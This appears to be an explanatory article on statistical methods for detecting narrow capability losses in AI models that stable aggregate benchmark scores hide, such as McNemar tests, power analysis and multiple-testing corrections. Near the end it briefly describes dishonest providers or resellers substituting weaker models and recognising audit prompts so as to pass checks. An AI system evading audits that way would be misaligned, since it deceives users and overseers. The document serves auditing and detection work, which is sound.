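# Detecting targeted capability regressions hidden inside stable aggregate scores

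## How a stable average can hide a loss

A targeted regression is a loss of performance on only one or a few kinds of task. It can happen when a company releases a new version of an AI model or changes how it runs an existing one, and the model's overall test results may stay level or even rise. People who use a model for only one kind of task are most at risk. If a model gets worse at identifying drug interactions but better at algebra, a pharmacist who uses it only to check drug interactions is worse off.

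Developers and outside evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An aggregate score is the average of a model's results over many tasks. A slice is a subset of test questions or user requests that share a domain, language, format or other feature, such as all medical questions or all requests written in Swahili. Selective degradation is a targeted regression that the provider causes on purpose.

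The problem predates today's language models. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) found that overall measures such as accuracy had concealed performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients. The affected subsets tended to be rare, poorly labelled, or only subtly different from other cases.

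### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 20 concern drug interactions. The old version of a model answers 80% of those 20 correctly and the new version 40%, so 8 correct answers disappear. On the other 980 questions the new version gains one percentage point, or about 9.8 questions. The total therefore rises by about 1.8 questions, which is 0.18 points. In general:

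change in total = (share of slice × change in slice) + (share of rest × change in rest)

Here the total changes by 0.02 × (−40) + 0.98 × (+1) = +0.18 points. A gain of 0.82 points on the other questions would cancel the loss. Even if the new version got all 20 questions wrong, the total would fall by only 1.6 points before any gains elsewhere. A longer benchmark with the same mix of questions does not reveal the loss in the total, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the small net gain.

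Real upgrades show the same pattern on a milder scale. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive OpenAI models 500 graduate-level questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose 2.3 points, while the score on the 57 medicine questions fell 3.2 points, from 71.3% to 68.1%. This is a fair illustration of how an average can dilute a loss, but it is weak evidence of a broader decline in medical knowledge, because the drop is equivalent to fewer than two questions and the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74.4% on the same questions.

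Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared small open models on 2,000 questions from four subjects. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3, yet in physics it was reliably worse on more questions than it was reliably better on. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but got worse in law. The Llama result is firmer because the total number of questions on which Qwen got worse was within the range that randomly relabelling the two versions could produce. Cacioli also notes that a two-point gain can come from a slight improvement on every question, a large improvement on a few, or many gains that narrowly outnumber many losses.

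Whether a hidden loss matters depends on what the average is used for. Someone whose requests resemble the benchmark's mix of questions will get the average result. But Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that one piece of knowledge does not substitute for another, so recalling one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count losses and gains separately for each question before averaging.

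### What a user reaches when calling a model

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model. An endpoint is the address a provider gives programs for sending requests to a model. The serving system is everything between the request and the answer: the weights, as well as hidden instructions, classifiers, routing, software and hardware.

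Some model names always refer to the same snapshot, while others are moved to newer ones. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company repointed the name "chat-latest" to a newer snapshot on 24 November 2026, as it does regularly. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect changes in behaviour between snapshots, and advises them to pin a version and run their own tests. This is because performance on some tasks might get worse even when most metrics improve, as OpenAI conceded in 2023 when it kept older models available after users complained, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry*.

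Pinning a snapshot protects a user against new training, but much of the serving system can still change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The same document says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change over time. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, but a user cannot check that from the model ID, which stays the same.

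### Where a loss can arise

| Source of the loss | Changes the weights? | Requests it touches |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Yes | All, though the harm may fall on a few subjects |
| Compression of the weights | Yes, by rounding them | All, with possibly uneven harm |
| Hidden instruction | No | All those sent through the product that carries it |
| Classifier or router | No | Only those it flags or redirects |
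| Software fault | Usually not | Those that reach the faulty code |

New training is the most familiar source of these hidden losses. Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training, before and after the training. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it also brought substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. In an average over all subjects, the gains would offset the losses.

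Providers can save money by compressing a model's weights, or the intermediate results it holds in memory while it works, so that each number takes fewer bits. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compressed intermediate results in a version of Llama 3.1, and its average score across several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points. Most work on compression reports such a difference in averages without checking whether chance could explain it.

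A product can also get worse while the model's weights stay the same. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, telling the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and two models dropped by 3% on one of them, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A separate software fault in the same product discarded the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Because each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", the complaints about these narrow losses together looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

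A classifier sorts requests by kind, and a router selects which model answers them. Together they allow a conditional intervention, which changes the answer only when a request is classified as a certain kind. One example is a fallback, which sends the request to a different and usually weaker model. If a benchmark has few questions of the flagged kind, the fallback will barely change the average score.

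Providers cause some of these losses by accident, as with the idle-session fault, and others by choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that the company chose to launch Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when one evaluator counted the model's refusals as failures, the overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, while the score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. In an intermediate case, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 to make it faster, knowing that its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence. That choice was deliberate and made openly, but it wasn't selective, because it applied to every kind of request. Test scores alone cannot establish intent, since a fault and a policy can produce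 the same wrong answers.

### Lost ability, changed behaviour and substitution

A drop in a slice's score has at least three possible causes, which need different remedies. The model may have lost the ability. It may still have the ability but behave differently, for example by formatting its answers in a new way, writing at a different length or refusing more often. Or a different model may be answering.

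It is hard to establish that a model has lost an ability. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, proposed that performance often drops after new training because the training disrupts the fit between model and task, while the underlying knowledge remains intact. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall all the facts, and then trained it on new people whose details overlapped only with set B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and only later declined permanently.

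Their explanation is that the new training pushed the model's internal representations of all the old facts in one shared direction, towards the kind of answer that the new facts required. The representations of the facts in A stayed distinct, but the model favoured that kind of answer over the correct ones. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse. A separate, slower drift that differed for each fact caused the lasting loss. So a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish knowledge that training erased from knowledge that it made inaccessible. The user gets a wrong answer in both cases, but a different prompt or a little retraining may recover the inaccessible knowledge.

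Changes in behaviour are easier to isolate, at least where the marking rule can vary. One of Xu and Wu's benchmarks tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and it has two official marking rules. Strict marking assesses each response as written, while loose marking first cleans up surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so nearly all of the loss was in formatting. Such a loss can still cause problems, because a program that expects a set format will fail on a correct answer in a different format.

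The remaining possibility is substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines it as a provider's use, intentional or not, of an alternative model behind the advertised name, whether a smaller relative, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that diverts each request at random with some small probability. If 5% of requests go to a model that is 20 points worse, the expected score drops by only one point, spread across all subjects. A router that diverts by topic would concentrate the drop in one slice. Substitution can also be accidental. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the component that chose which underlying model should answer broke for part of a day. No model had lost any ability, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" because of the fault,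 according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

### Telling a loss from chance

Scores also vary when the model hasn't changed. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and Kübler and colleagues note that even with that randomness switched off, rounding errors can change a response depending on the hardware, software and batch used to process the request. An evaluator therefore needs a rule for deciding when a drop is too large to attribute to chance.

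For the 20 questions on drug interactions, we assume the old version had an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. The evaluator will raise an alarm if the new version gets 12 or fewer right. This example treats the old rate as known and the questions as independent and equally hard, which real comparisons cannot do.

- The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing has changed. Example: the new version still has an 80% chance on each question.
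- The p-value is the chance, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as bad as the one observed. Example: 8 right answers give a p-value of about 0.0001, and 14 give about 0.20.
- A false alarm is an alarm about a model that has not changed. Example: an unchanged model gets 12 or fewer right about 3% of the time.
- A missed loss is a real loss that raises no alarm. Example: a model that has slipped to 70% escapes this rule about 77% of the time.
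- Power is the chance that the test detects a loss of a given size when the loss is real. Example: the rule has 98% power against a fall to 40%, but only 23% against a fall to 70%.

Twenty questions are thus plenty to detect a collapse but far too few to detect a slip. The total score is worse at detecting either. Even without gains elsewhere to offset it, the collapse lowers a 1,000-question score by 0.8 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points for a score around 80%.

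The tolerated rate of false alarms is a convention. Kübler and colleagues use 5%, the default in much research, and remark that the figure has no deeper meaning. *API-TAIL* allows 10% for any honest provider. People often misread p-values, so Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to the errors, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A later review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found the errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. One error is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value of 0.20 for 14 right answers does not mean there is a 20% chance that the model is unchanged, nor does it show that the model has not got worse.

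### Kinds of evidence

Researchers who deliberately damage one ability of a model know what they removed, so they can measure how often a detection method finds it, but not how often such losses occur in practice. Comparing successive snapshots reveals losses in models that people use, but seldom the cause. Repeatedly testing a live endpoint can show when a change happened and catch faults in the serving system, provided the test requests resemble the affected ones. A private test set, which a user or evaluator keeps unpublished so that developers don't train models on it, covers the slice its owner cares about, but usually has few questions and therefore little statistical power. Providers' accounts of incidents are the best evidence about causes, but they cover only the incidents that a provider noticed and decided to explain.

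## The statistics of comparing two versions on the same questions

Suppose an evaluator asks the old and new versions of a model the same 200 questions, and the score falls from 80% to 74%. The obvious check is to compare the gap with the combined sampling error of the two scores. That gives a p-value of about 0.076, above the usual 5% threshold, so the evaluator would attribute the drop to chance.

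This check treats the two scores as independent, as if each version had faced its own set of questions. But a question that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one too. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores together and has little effect on the gap between them. In symbols:

variance of the difference = variance of old score + variance of new score − 2 × covariance

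The naive check leaves out the covariance term. In a typical case given by Kübler and colleagues in their ICLR 2026 work on compressed models, both versions score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the questions. Ignoring the covariance then overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar showed that only the questions on which the two versions disagree matter for deciding whether their accuracies differ. The 200 questions might divide like this:

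| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

A flip is a question that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Of the 24 flips here, 18 are negative (from right to wrong) and 6 are positive (from wrong to right). If the two versions were equally accurate, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, so the number of negative flips would behave like the number of heads in 24 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 18 or more heads is about 0.011, so the same answers that earlier looked like noise are fairly strong evidence of a loss.

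Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is exact because the p-value comes directly from the binomial distribution, whereas McNemar used an approximation. It is one-sided because it tests only for losses, which halves the p-value whenever the score has fallen. The halving is valid only if the evaluator chose the one-sided version before seeing the results.

The test cannot reach the 5% threshold with fewer than five flips, because four flips, all negative, give a p-value of 0.0625. A slice of 20 questions with a 10% flip rate yields about two flips.

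Both versions must also get the same prompts and the same marking. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) kept a model's responses to a set of school mathematics problems fixed and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer, which raised the score from 23% to 57%.

### How many questions a test needs

For a benchmark with many questions, Kübler and colleagues give this approximation of a test's power, its chance of detecting a real loss:

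power = 1 − Φ(t − δ√(N/p))

N is the number of questions, δ is the true drop in accuracy and p is the flip rate. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and t is the threshold, which is 1.645 if the evaluator accepts false alarms 5% of the time. In the worked example, δ is 0.06, N is 200 and p is 0.12, so δ√(N/p) is about 2.45. The power is therefore about 79%, meaning the test would miss a real six-point loss roughly one time in five.

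Turned round, the formula gives the number of questions needed for 80% power:

| Flip rate | 5-point drop | 2-point drop | 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 1,550 | 6,180 |
| 20% | 490 | 3,090 | 12,370 |
| 30% | 740 | 4,640 | 18,550 |

Halving the drop quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. A drop of a given size is harder to detect when more answers flip between versions, because the flips that cancel out add noise to the surplus of negative flips.

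Two separately trained models disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, which typically have a flip rate near 10%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference on a question is roughly a(1 − a) when each model answers once, where a is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this gives a flip rate of about 16%, and detecting a 2-point drop then takes around 2,470 questions.

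A question that never flips adds computation but no signal. If an evaluator deletes every question on which the versions agree, the number of questions shrinks from N to Np, the drop grows from δ to δ/p, and the flip rate rises from p to 1, so δ√(N/p) stays the same. Evaluators don't know in advance which questions will flip, but repeated answers from the old version can help predict them. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 ten times, with a little randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. On 5,604 questions the result never varied. Dropping those nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. Xu and Wu used a similar screen to choose whole benchmarks. They rejected several popular ones because only 7% to 27% of the questions were at all difficult, but not impossible, for the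 current GPT models.

This screen suits compression, which shifts every answer slightly and flips the ones that were already close, but it is risky when the regression is targeted. If the old version always answered questions on drug interactions correctly, the screen would drop them all, and a router that began sending those questions to a weaker model would go unnoticed. Questions that the old version always gets wrong are safer to drop, because the new version can't do worse on them.

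### The test applied to compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on 17 altered setups of four open models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in all (20,282 for the largest model). They computed three p-values for each setup and flagged the setup if any of them fell below 5%. The pooled test counts the flips from all the benchmarks together. The max-drop test picks the benchmark with the most striking loss and uses simulation to correct for that selection. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' separate p-values.

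| Model and change | Change in score, points | Flip rate | Pooled p-value | Max-drop p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, identical rerun | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different hardware | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit floating point | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights only | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit intermediate results | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0009 |
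| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit intermediate results | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 |

The test did not flag any of the four setups that should lose nothing in theory: the rerun, the change of hardware, a change of serving software and a change in the number of processors. It flagged all three models with 4-bit weights and a model whose developers had removed half its weights. One of the 4-bit models, the 70B version of Llama, had fallen from 57% to 18%. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the serving software, because the same model did much better when they spot-checked it in another program.

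They say that the method can "confidently" attribute even a drop of 0.3% to real degradation. That is too strong for the case they have in mind, the last row of the table, which has 453 negative flips and 395 positive ones. The drop is probably real, but the evidence is modest. Fisher's method gave a p-value of 0.076, which is not significant at the 5% level. Flagging a model when any of three tests is significant also allows a false alarm rate above 5%. To keep that rate at or below 5%, an evaluator would require a p-value below 0.017 from at least one test, and this model would not be flagged.

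The pooled score of the model with 8-bit weights fell by only about 0.1 points, but its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell by 1.1 points, with 17 negative flips and 4 positive ones. The max-drop test detected the GPQA drop and the pooled test did not. However, with 17 setups tested, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one max-drop result this extreme even if none of the setups had got worse.

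### Is it enough to count flips?

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of looking at flips in compressed models. They found that compression usually changed accuracy by no more than 2%, while the share of answers that flipped was often above 5% and reached 13.6%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one. Their explanation starts with the model's margin, the difference in probability between its first and second choices. This tends to be small when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. With four options, a wrong answer that changes also has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

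Dutta and colleagues concluded that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a compressed model can replace the original, and proposed the flip rate as a measure of how much the two differ. Models with many flips also wrote worse answers in open-ended conversations.

Kübler and colleagues object that the 2% threshold is arbitrary and ignores sampling error. They also point out that flips occur even when the model is unchanged, as in the rerun. In Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit floating point and 8-bit intermediate results produced almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second reduced accuracy. In the 70B model, two compressed versions got significantly worse with flip rates of only 4.2%. No single flip rate separates damage from noise. A natural null hypothesis is that negative and positive flips are equally likely.

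Kübler and colleagues are right on the question of whether a model has got worse. Dutta and colleagues were asking whether it has changed, which can matter to a user even when the gains balance the losses. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original and found 145 in which both had exactly the same score. In 128 of those, the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right.

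McNemar's test finds no loss in that last case, which is both a strength and a weakness. If the 34 losses were all in one subject and the 34 gains in another, a test of the whole benchmark would miss a severe targeted regression, just as the average does. The evaluator has to run the test on the slice, and correct for false alarms when searching many slices. The flip rate can help the evaluator decide where to look if there is a baseline to compare it with. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the researchers Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips in excess of those that a restart, a different batch or different serving software would produce.

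### Why one answer per question is not enough

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Its pass probability for a question is the chance that it answers correctly on any one attempt. If the pass probability is 60% in both versions, a single attempt by each produces a flip 48% of the time, even though nothing has changed. These flips are equally likely in either direction, so McNemar's test remains valid, but they raise the flip rate, which reduces the test's power.

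Repeating a question gives an estimate of its pass probability. Xu and Wu had 50 answers to each question from each GPT model, and they compared the two versions' counts of right answers using Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts. To count a question as changed, they also required its pass probability to move by at least 20 points. A wide margin is reasonable because, even with 50 attempts per version, the difference has an error of about 10 points when a model is right about half the time. To check the method, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the whole analysis each time. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question registered as changed.

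Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has really improved. The index divides a change by its standard error and treats any result beyond 1.96 as real. If one version answers a question correctly in 9 of 10 attempts and the other in 4 of 10, the change passes that threshold. Testing each question only once misses many changes of this kind.

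Making the model deterministic would take less computation, but identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

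The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total slightly. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software changes the order of its additions according to the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. When two continuations are almost equally probable, a rounding difference decides between them, and the rest of the answer can diverge. Thinking Machines, an AI company, rewrote the relevant software so that batch size had no effect, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Only the server's operator can make this change, so it does not help an outsider testing a commercial endpoint. Xu and Wu could not set the temperature either, because the GPT models they tested do not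 accept one.

Where temperature zero is available, it helps less than it seems to. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using it to reduce noise. For true-or-false questions whose pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance of a single mark at normal temperature is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At temperature zero, the model's answer to each question is always right or always wrong. This removes the randomness but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, found a consistent result in an experiment with systems that search for documents before answering. Temperature zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but did not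 make comparisons between systems more precise.

### More questions or more repeats

An evaluator with a fixed budget can ask more questions or ask each one more often. Miller's formula for the smallest drop that a test can reliably detect shows the trade-off:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √((ω² + σ²_old/K + σ²_new/K) / N)

K is the number of answers per question, and ω² measures how much the change in pass probability varies from one question to the next. The two σ² terms are the variance of a single answer from each version, averaged over questions. For a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ + z₂ is 2.8. Increasing K reduces only the noise from the σ² terms, while adding questions also reduces the noise from ω².

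In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, each σ² is 1/6 and there are 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable drop from 13.2 points to 7.5. Spreading the same 1,980 answers per version over 1,980 different questions would lower it further, to about 4.2. If new questions cost nothing, a fixed budget is best spent on one answer per question.

Good questions do cost something, particularly if they have to be new and checked by an expert. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of repeats when the score of a single model is the target:

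best K = √((answer variance × cost of a question) / (question variance × cost of an answer))

In one study, 16 models each attempted 99 recent programming problems five times. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness for repeats to remove. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%. Repeats became worthwhile when adding a new problem took more than about 3.5 times the resources of generating one answer, and five repeats were best when it took nearly 90 times.

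Repeating questions helps more when comparing two versions than when scoring one. The two versions share most of the variation in difficulty, and pairing removes it, so the randomness of the answers makes up more of the variation that remains. Wang found that this randomness was the larger part in most comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models falls from 11 points without pairing to 8 with it, and to between 2 and 4 if the evaluator also averages many answers. Evaluators can get more precision from the same number of answers by repeating mainly the questions whose results vary. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports that this reduced the variance of a score by 13% to 34% on average compared with repeating every question equally. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines a method of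 dividing the budget between tasks and repeats with a new way of calculating the margin of error. Together, these made the margin about 31% narrower in the median case on a coding benchmark.

The choice also depends on whether the questions are the full set of interest or a sample from a larger one. If a hospital will only ever ask its 20 standard questions on drug interactions, it can measure the loss on those 20 as precisely as it likes by repeating them. But if the 20 are a sample of everything its pharmacists might ask, repeats can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

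### Questions that are not independent

Counting repeated runs of a question as separate questions can make the p-value far too small. Suppose that in the worked example each version gives exactly the same answers three times. Counting all 600 results separately would produce 54 negative and 18 positive flips, and the p-value would drop from 0.011 to about 0.00001, even though the repeats added no information. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the repeats for each question first and then use a permutation test. The test randomly swaps the two versions' averages, question by question, many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a drop at least as large as the real one.

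Questions can also depend on one another. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and some multilingual tests translate the same question into several languages. If the 18 negative flips in the worked example came from three passages with six questions each, they would be closer to three pieces of evidence than to 18. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary variance for how much results within each group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice as large for a mathematics test translated into ten languages, and just 10% larger for another reading test.

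Clustering matters more for slices than for whole benchmarks, because a slice defined by language or source document may contain only a handful of groups. An evaluator can adapt the permutation test by swapping the two versions' scores for a whole group at a time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to paraphrases by resampling each question together with all its rewordings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered standard errors to more than two models.

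### "No significant drop" is not "no drop"

Suppose the 24 flips had been 13 negative and 11 positive. The score would have fallen by one point, with a p-value of 0.42. A company could truthfully announce that the new version shows no significant loss, even though the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3, a range that includes losses many users would notice. A smaller test would have been even less likely to detect a loss, and it would have supported the same announcement.

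To show that a new version has lost nothing important, the evaluator must first choose a margin, which is the smallest loss that would matter. A non-inferiority test then tries to reject the null hypothesis that the loss is at least as large as the margin. An equivalence test does this in both directions, to show that the new version is neither worse nor better by as much as the margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests at 5%, which amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin on both sides. With a margin of 3 points, the result above would fail both the non-inferiority test and the equivalence test. The non-inferiority test is enough for an evaluator who is only worried about regressions.

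Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, taken from papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh says that readers therefore cannot check the claims against any standard their authors set, but does not say that the claims are false. Five of the sources reported too little to assess numerically. Of the other 11, only one used fewer questions than the approximate number that Singh's formula requires for a 2-point margin. Among 309 comparisons published by one vendor of compressed models, 17% had enough data to demonstrate equivalence within 2 points and 6% showed a significant difference. Most of the rest could support neither conclusion.

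Singh also calculates how many questions such a demonstration needs, assuming the two models are equally accurate. For a 2-point margin, the typical figure is 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 749 on GPQA. The number depends on how often answers flip, and compressed models flip fewer answers on GPQA, even though it is the harder test. These figures give 80% power for non-inferiority but only about 60% for equivalence, although Singh presents them as giving 80% for equivalence. Reaching 80% for equivalence would take nearly 40% more questions.

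*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* guards against several of these errors by fixing the equivalence margin in advance and also comparing two samples from the same model, where any "change" must be a false alarm.

These requirements apply to each slice separately. With a slice of 60 questions, each asked once, and a flip rate of 10%, an evaluator would have 80% power to rule out only losses of about 10 points or more.

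## Searching many slices and watching over time

An evaluator who does not know which slice got worse must test many of them, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. If a benchmark has 50 slices, none has changed, and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, an average of 2.5 slices will falsely appear worse. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

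### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 50 slices, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the slices depend on one another. At a flip rate of 10%, detecting a 5-point drop 80% of the time then takes about 620 questions per slice instead of 250, according to the single-slice power formula. With 250 questions, power is only 28%. A slice of 60 questions is usually too small to test this way, because it yields about six flips of any kind, and a p-value below 0.1% requires at least ten flips, even if all of them are negative.

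Two other corrections set a different threshold for each p-value. Take eight slices, sorted from the smallest p-value to the largest:

| Slice | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.001 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | 0.05 × 1/8 = 0.0063 |
| Law | 0.007 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | 0.05 × 2/8 = 0.0125 |
| Chemistry | 0.021 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | 0.05 × 3/8 = 0.0188 |
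| Swahili | 0.024 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | 0.05 × 4/8 = 0.0250 |
| History | 0.040 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 0.05 × 5/8 = 0.0313 |
| Physics | 0.20 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 0.05 × 6/8 = 0.0375 |
| Algebra | 0.45 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 0.05 × 7/8 = 0.0438 |
| Programming | 0.81 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | 0.05 × 8/8 = 0.0500 |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold. The p-values for medicine and law are below their thresholds and the one for chemistry is not, so the method flags only medicine and law. Bonferroni would use a threshold of 0.0063 for all eight slices and flag only medicine. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer slices, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

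The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then flags that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value. Here that slice is Swahili, so the method flags four slices, including chemistry, even though chemistry's p-value is above its own threshold. With no correction, history would count as a loss too.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised, provided the tests are independent or positively related. Xu and Wu chose Benjamini-Hochberg to compare GPT versions on hundreds of individual questions, where one false alarm among dozens of alarms does little harm. They also cite the data company Toloka's comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows, which used Holm's method.

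Benjamini-Hochberg helps most when many slices have got worse. If only one has, its p-value will usually have to pass the first threshold in the table, which is the Bonferroni threshold.

### When only a few slices have changed

Several losses can each be too small to pass a corrected threshold but still be detectable together from their p-values. Suppose 7 of the 50 slices have p-values below 5%, but none is below the corrected threshold of 0.1%. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.5 such slices, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so seven is 2.9 standard deviations above that average.

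Higher criticism, a test that the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's, makes this comparison at every cut-off and keeps the largest excess:

HC = max over k of √m × (k/m − p₍ₖ₎) / √(p₍ₖ₎ × (1 − p₍ₖ₎))

Here m is the number of slices and p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value. Because HC is the largest of many excesses, the usual table for a single test doesn't apply. An evaluator can get a suitable threshold by shuffling the version labels and recomputing HC many times. A significant result means that some slices have got worse but doesn't identify them, so its main use is to justify collecting more questions.

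The Cauchy combination test also suits evidence concentrated in a few places. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used it to check whether resellers serve the model they advertise. They repeatedly sent five simple multiple-choice prompts to an endpoint and compared its answers with a trusted endpoint's. They needed a test that a few uninformative prompts would not weaken, because a dishonest reseller might recognise some of the prompts and send only those to the real model. The test converts each p-value to tan[π(0.5 − p)] and averages the results. The converted value is close to zero for an ordinary p-value and very large for a tiny one.

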